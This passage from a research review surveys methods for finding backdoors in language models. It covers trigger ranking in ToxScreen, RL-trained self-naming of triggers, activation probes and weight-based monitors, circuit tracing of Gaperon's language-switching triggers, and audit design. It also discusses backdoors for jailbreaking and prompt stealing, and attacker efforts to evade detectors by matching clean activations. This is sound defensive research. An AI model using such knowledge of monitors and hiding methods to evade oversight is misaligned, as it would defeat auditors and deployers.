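### When the auditor knows the payload

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) assume that the auditor has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no clean version of the model and no training data, which an attacker might have deleted. They built a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models. Their token ranking sorts single tokens by how often each sets off the payload. They ran it on about 24,000 random tokens and deliberately included the planted trigger.

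The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Ranking first was not always convincing evidence of a backdoor. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the jailbreak trigger worked on 97% of harmful requests, but the median random token also worked on 53%.

To separate planted triggers from ordinary jailbreak strings, Hughes and colleagues used the coupling between the model's refusal and the weights that carry it out. They call this coupling σ₁ and compare its value with and without a candidate c:

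ρ(c) = σ₁ with the candidate / σ₁ without it

Most planted triggers brought ρ to 0.8 or below, while most other successful strings left it above 0.8. This is a promising way to identify the planted trigger because it requires no clean model. But the researchers describe the method with a threshold of 0.7 and report the result with 0.8, so the threshold needs testing on new models.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, trained backdoored models to name their own triggers. Two of the five backdoors they tested were jailbreaks, and another was SHIP, which defeats a deployer's system prompt. Without this training, poisoned models could not name their triggers. One explanation is that a model trained to produce a harmful answer after a trigger doesn't automatically learn to trace the answer back to the trigger.

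The researchers first fine-tuned each model on its training examples in reverse, with the answer as the input and the question as the output. They then used reinforcement learning. The model proposed a trigger, the software tried it on ten requests, and the model earned a reward based on the success rate a and a length score l:

reward = (a + a × l) / 2

A one-token candidate has a length score of 1, so if it works on nine requests in ten, it scores 0.9 overall. A 20-token candidate with the same success rate has a length score of about 0.53 and scores 0.69 overall. Shorter triggers therefore score higher at the same success rate, but a short string that doesn't work scores zero.

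The researchers scored each model by how closely the best of five guesses matched the real trigger, from 0 to 1. Before reinforcement learning, no model scored above 0.008. Afterwards, the scores ranged from 0.54 to 1.00. In four of the five cases, the rewards rose suddenly. The lowest score came from a model that named half of a repetitive trigger, and that half was enough to set off the payload.

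Reinforcement learning failed when the researchers skipped the reversed examples, which contained the trigger. The method therefore suits a developer that still has the poisoned dataset but doesn't know which part is poisoned. An outside auditor with only the weights could not use it. In the insecure-code model, the training also rewarded natural phrases that worked as triggers although nobody had planted them.

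### Watching for the trigger in use

Some methods don't look for a backdoor in advance. They monitor the model's activations and raise an alarm when a trigger arrives. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried this on sleeper agents with linear probes, which are simple classifiers of the form:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations for the current input, and the weights w come from comparing activations on contrasting pairs of texts. The pairs could be generic and did not have to contain the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports an AUROC above 99%, meaning a randomly chosen triggered input scored higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time.

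A later monitor, Watch the Weights, flags a prompt when the model's activations align unusually well with the directions that fine-tuning changed most. Khilar reports that it caught 56–100% of backdoor prompts with a false alarm rate of at most 1%. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that the tests included models with jailbreak backdoors planted through poisoned human feedback.

These monitors are useful to a company that runs a model itself, since it could block a reply that leaks a prompt before sending it. They can't certify a model before release, because they detect a backdoor only when an input triggers it. Building a probe also requires a rough idea of the payload, and Watch the Weights requires the base model.

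### The circuit behind a harmless trigger

Whether probes would work on a backdoor planted in pre-training depends on how the model carries the trigger's signal. Two studies traced this for the language-switching triggers in the Gaperon models. Both used activation patching. Researchers save the activations from a run with the real trigger, insert one of them into a run with a spoiled trigger, and see how far the output returns to French:

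recovery = 100 × (patched − spoiled) / (real − spoiled)

Each term is the model's preference for French tokens over English ones. If the preference is 8 with the real trigger, −4 with the spoiled one and 2 after patching, the inserted part accounts for 50% of the effect.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* found that the trigger switches the 8-billion-parameter model to French in three stages. In the first few layers, attention heads, which move information between tokens, gather the trigger into the last position. The signal then passes through the middle layers. In the last layer, one component accounts for about 62% of the switch.

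In the middle layers, a probe trained to recognise French mostly classified the triggered text as English, but disrupting the last position in any of those layers stopped the switch to French. A defender who looked for signs of the payload in those layers would have missed the backdoor. The researchers suggest that the model stores the signal in a direction unrelated to its normal representation of French. However, they found that this normal direction is poorly defined in those layers, so their explanation is less certain than the probe's failure.

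*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) compares the ten attention heads most important for the trigger with the ten most important for ordinary text in the same language. Across three model sizes, the two lists had three to six heads in common. The overlap, measured as the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads in the two lists, ranged from 0.18 to 0.43. By chance, it would have been below 0.01.

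The trigger therefore partly reuses components that the model already has. An auditor who looks for a separate, abnormal part of the network could miss it, and removing the shared heads could damage the model's ability to write French. Lasnier and colleagues suggest monitoring the components known to control a behaviour, but leave open whether harmful backdoors work the same way. The evidence for jailbreaks is mixed. The coupling measured in *ToxScreen* suggests that triggers interfere with the normal refusal mechanism. But Hughes and colleagues also found that the strength of the model's internal refusal signal differed too little between backdoored and clean models to serve as a detector.

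### Backdoors planted to test the audit

A developer could test its auditors by planting harmless backdoors without telling them the triggers. Gaperon shows that a developer can plant such backdoors during pre-training. For prompt stealing, the backdoor could make the model copy only a marked piece of dummy text. A harmless stand-in for a jailbreak is harder to design because the payload has to overcome real safety training.

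Such a test needs backdoored models, clean models, and control models that have seen the trigger without learning a payload. It also needs a fair number of triggers. If auditors found all of 20 independently designed backdoors, the 95% lower confidence bound on their success rate would be 0.05^(1/20), or about 86%. That figure would apply only to backdoors like those tested.

There are good reasons to doubt that an audit's success on researchers' backdoors predicts its success on an attacker's. Poisoned examples made up half of the fixed-reply training data in Microsoft's test and usually 10% of the training data in *ToxScreen*. Both shares are far larger than the one Souly and colleagues needed for their gibberish attack in pre-training. Hughes and colleagues consider cheap fine-tuning of this kind unrealistic, partly because it had side effects on their models. An attacker could also read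 the published detection methods and try to evade them.

Hiding a backdoor may make it less effective, though. Hughes and colleagues trained some models to match a clean model's activations and outputs whenever the trigger was absent. Their jailbreak backdoors then worked on only about 9% of triggered requests on average, compared with 39% without the extra training. They suggest that hiding the backdoor conflicts with jailbreaking the model, because the matching suppresses a change needed to disable refusals. But Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a jailbreak backdoor to leave no trace, so the conflict may depend on how strictly the attacker tries to match the clean model.

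An audit that can't find a crude backdoor in a small model will probably miss a careful one in a large model, but finding the crude backdoor is weaker evidence that the audit would find the careful one. Running Microsoft's scanner on Gaperon would be a useful next step, since Gaperon's trigger came from pre-training and the auditors did not design it. None of the Gaperon or Microsoft studies reports trying this.

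### Audits by developers and governments

The largest government effort described here is IARPA's TrojAI programme, which produced test models and detection methods but was not an inspection service. Reese and colleagues conclude that detection and mitigation are still hard enough to need more research. Khilar quotes the programme's finding that weight analysis works best on small models when clean reference models are available, and gets much worse on large, complex models. Frontier developers have very large models and few comparable clean ones.

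Microsoft scans prominent models in its Foundry catalogue for malicious code, but not for learned behaviour. It presents the backdoor scanner as groundwork for checking models at scale, but does not report using it on the catalogue. Neither Microsoft nor Reese and colleagues describe an audit of a deployed commercial chatbot for jailbreak or prompt-stealing triggers.

The closest thing to a published audit of released models is the control group in Microsoft's experiment, which consisted of 13 models, including Llama-2-13b-chat. The scanner found no backdoor in any of them, but Bullwinkel and colleagues scanned them to count false alarms, which meant assuming they were clean.
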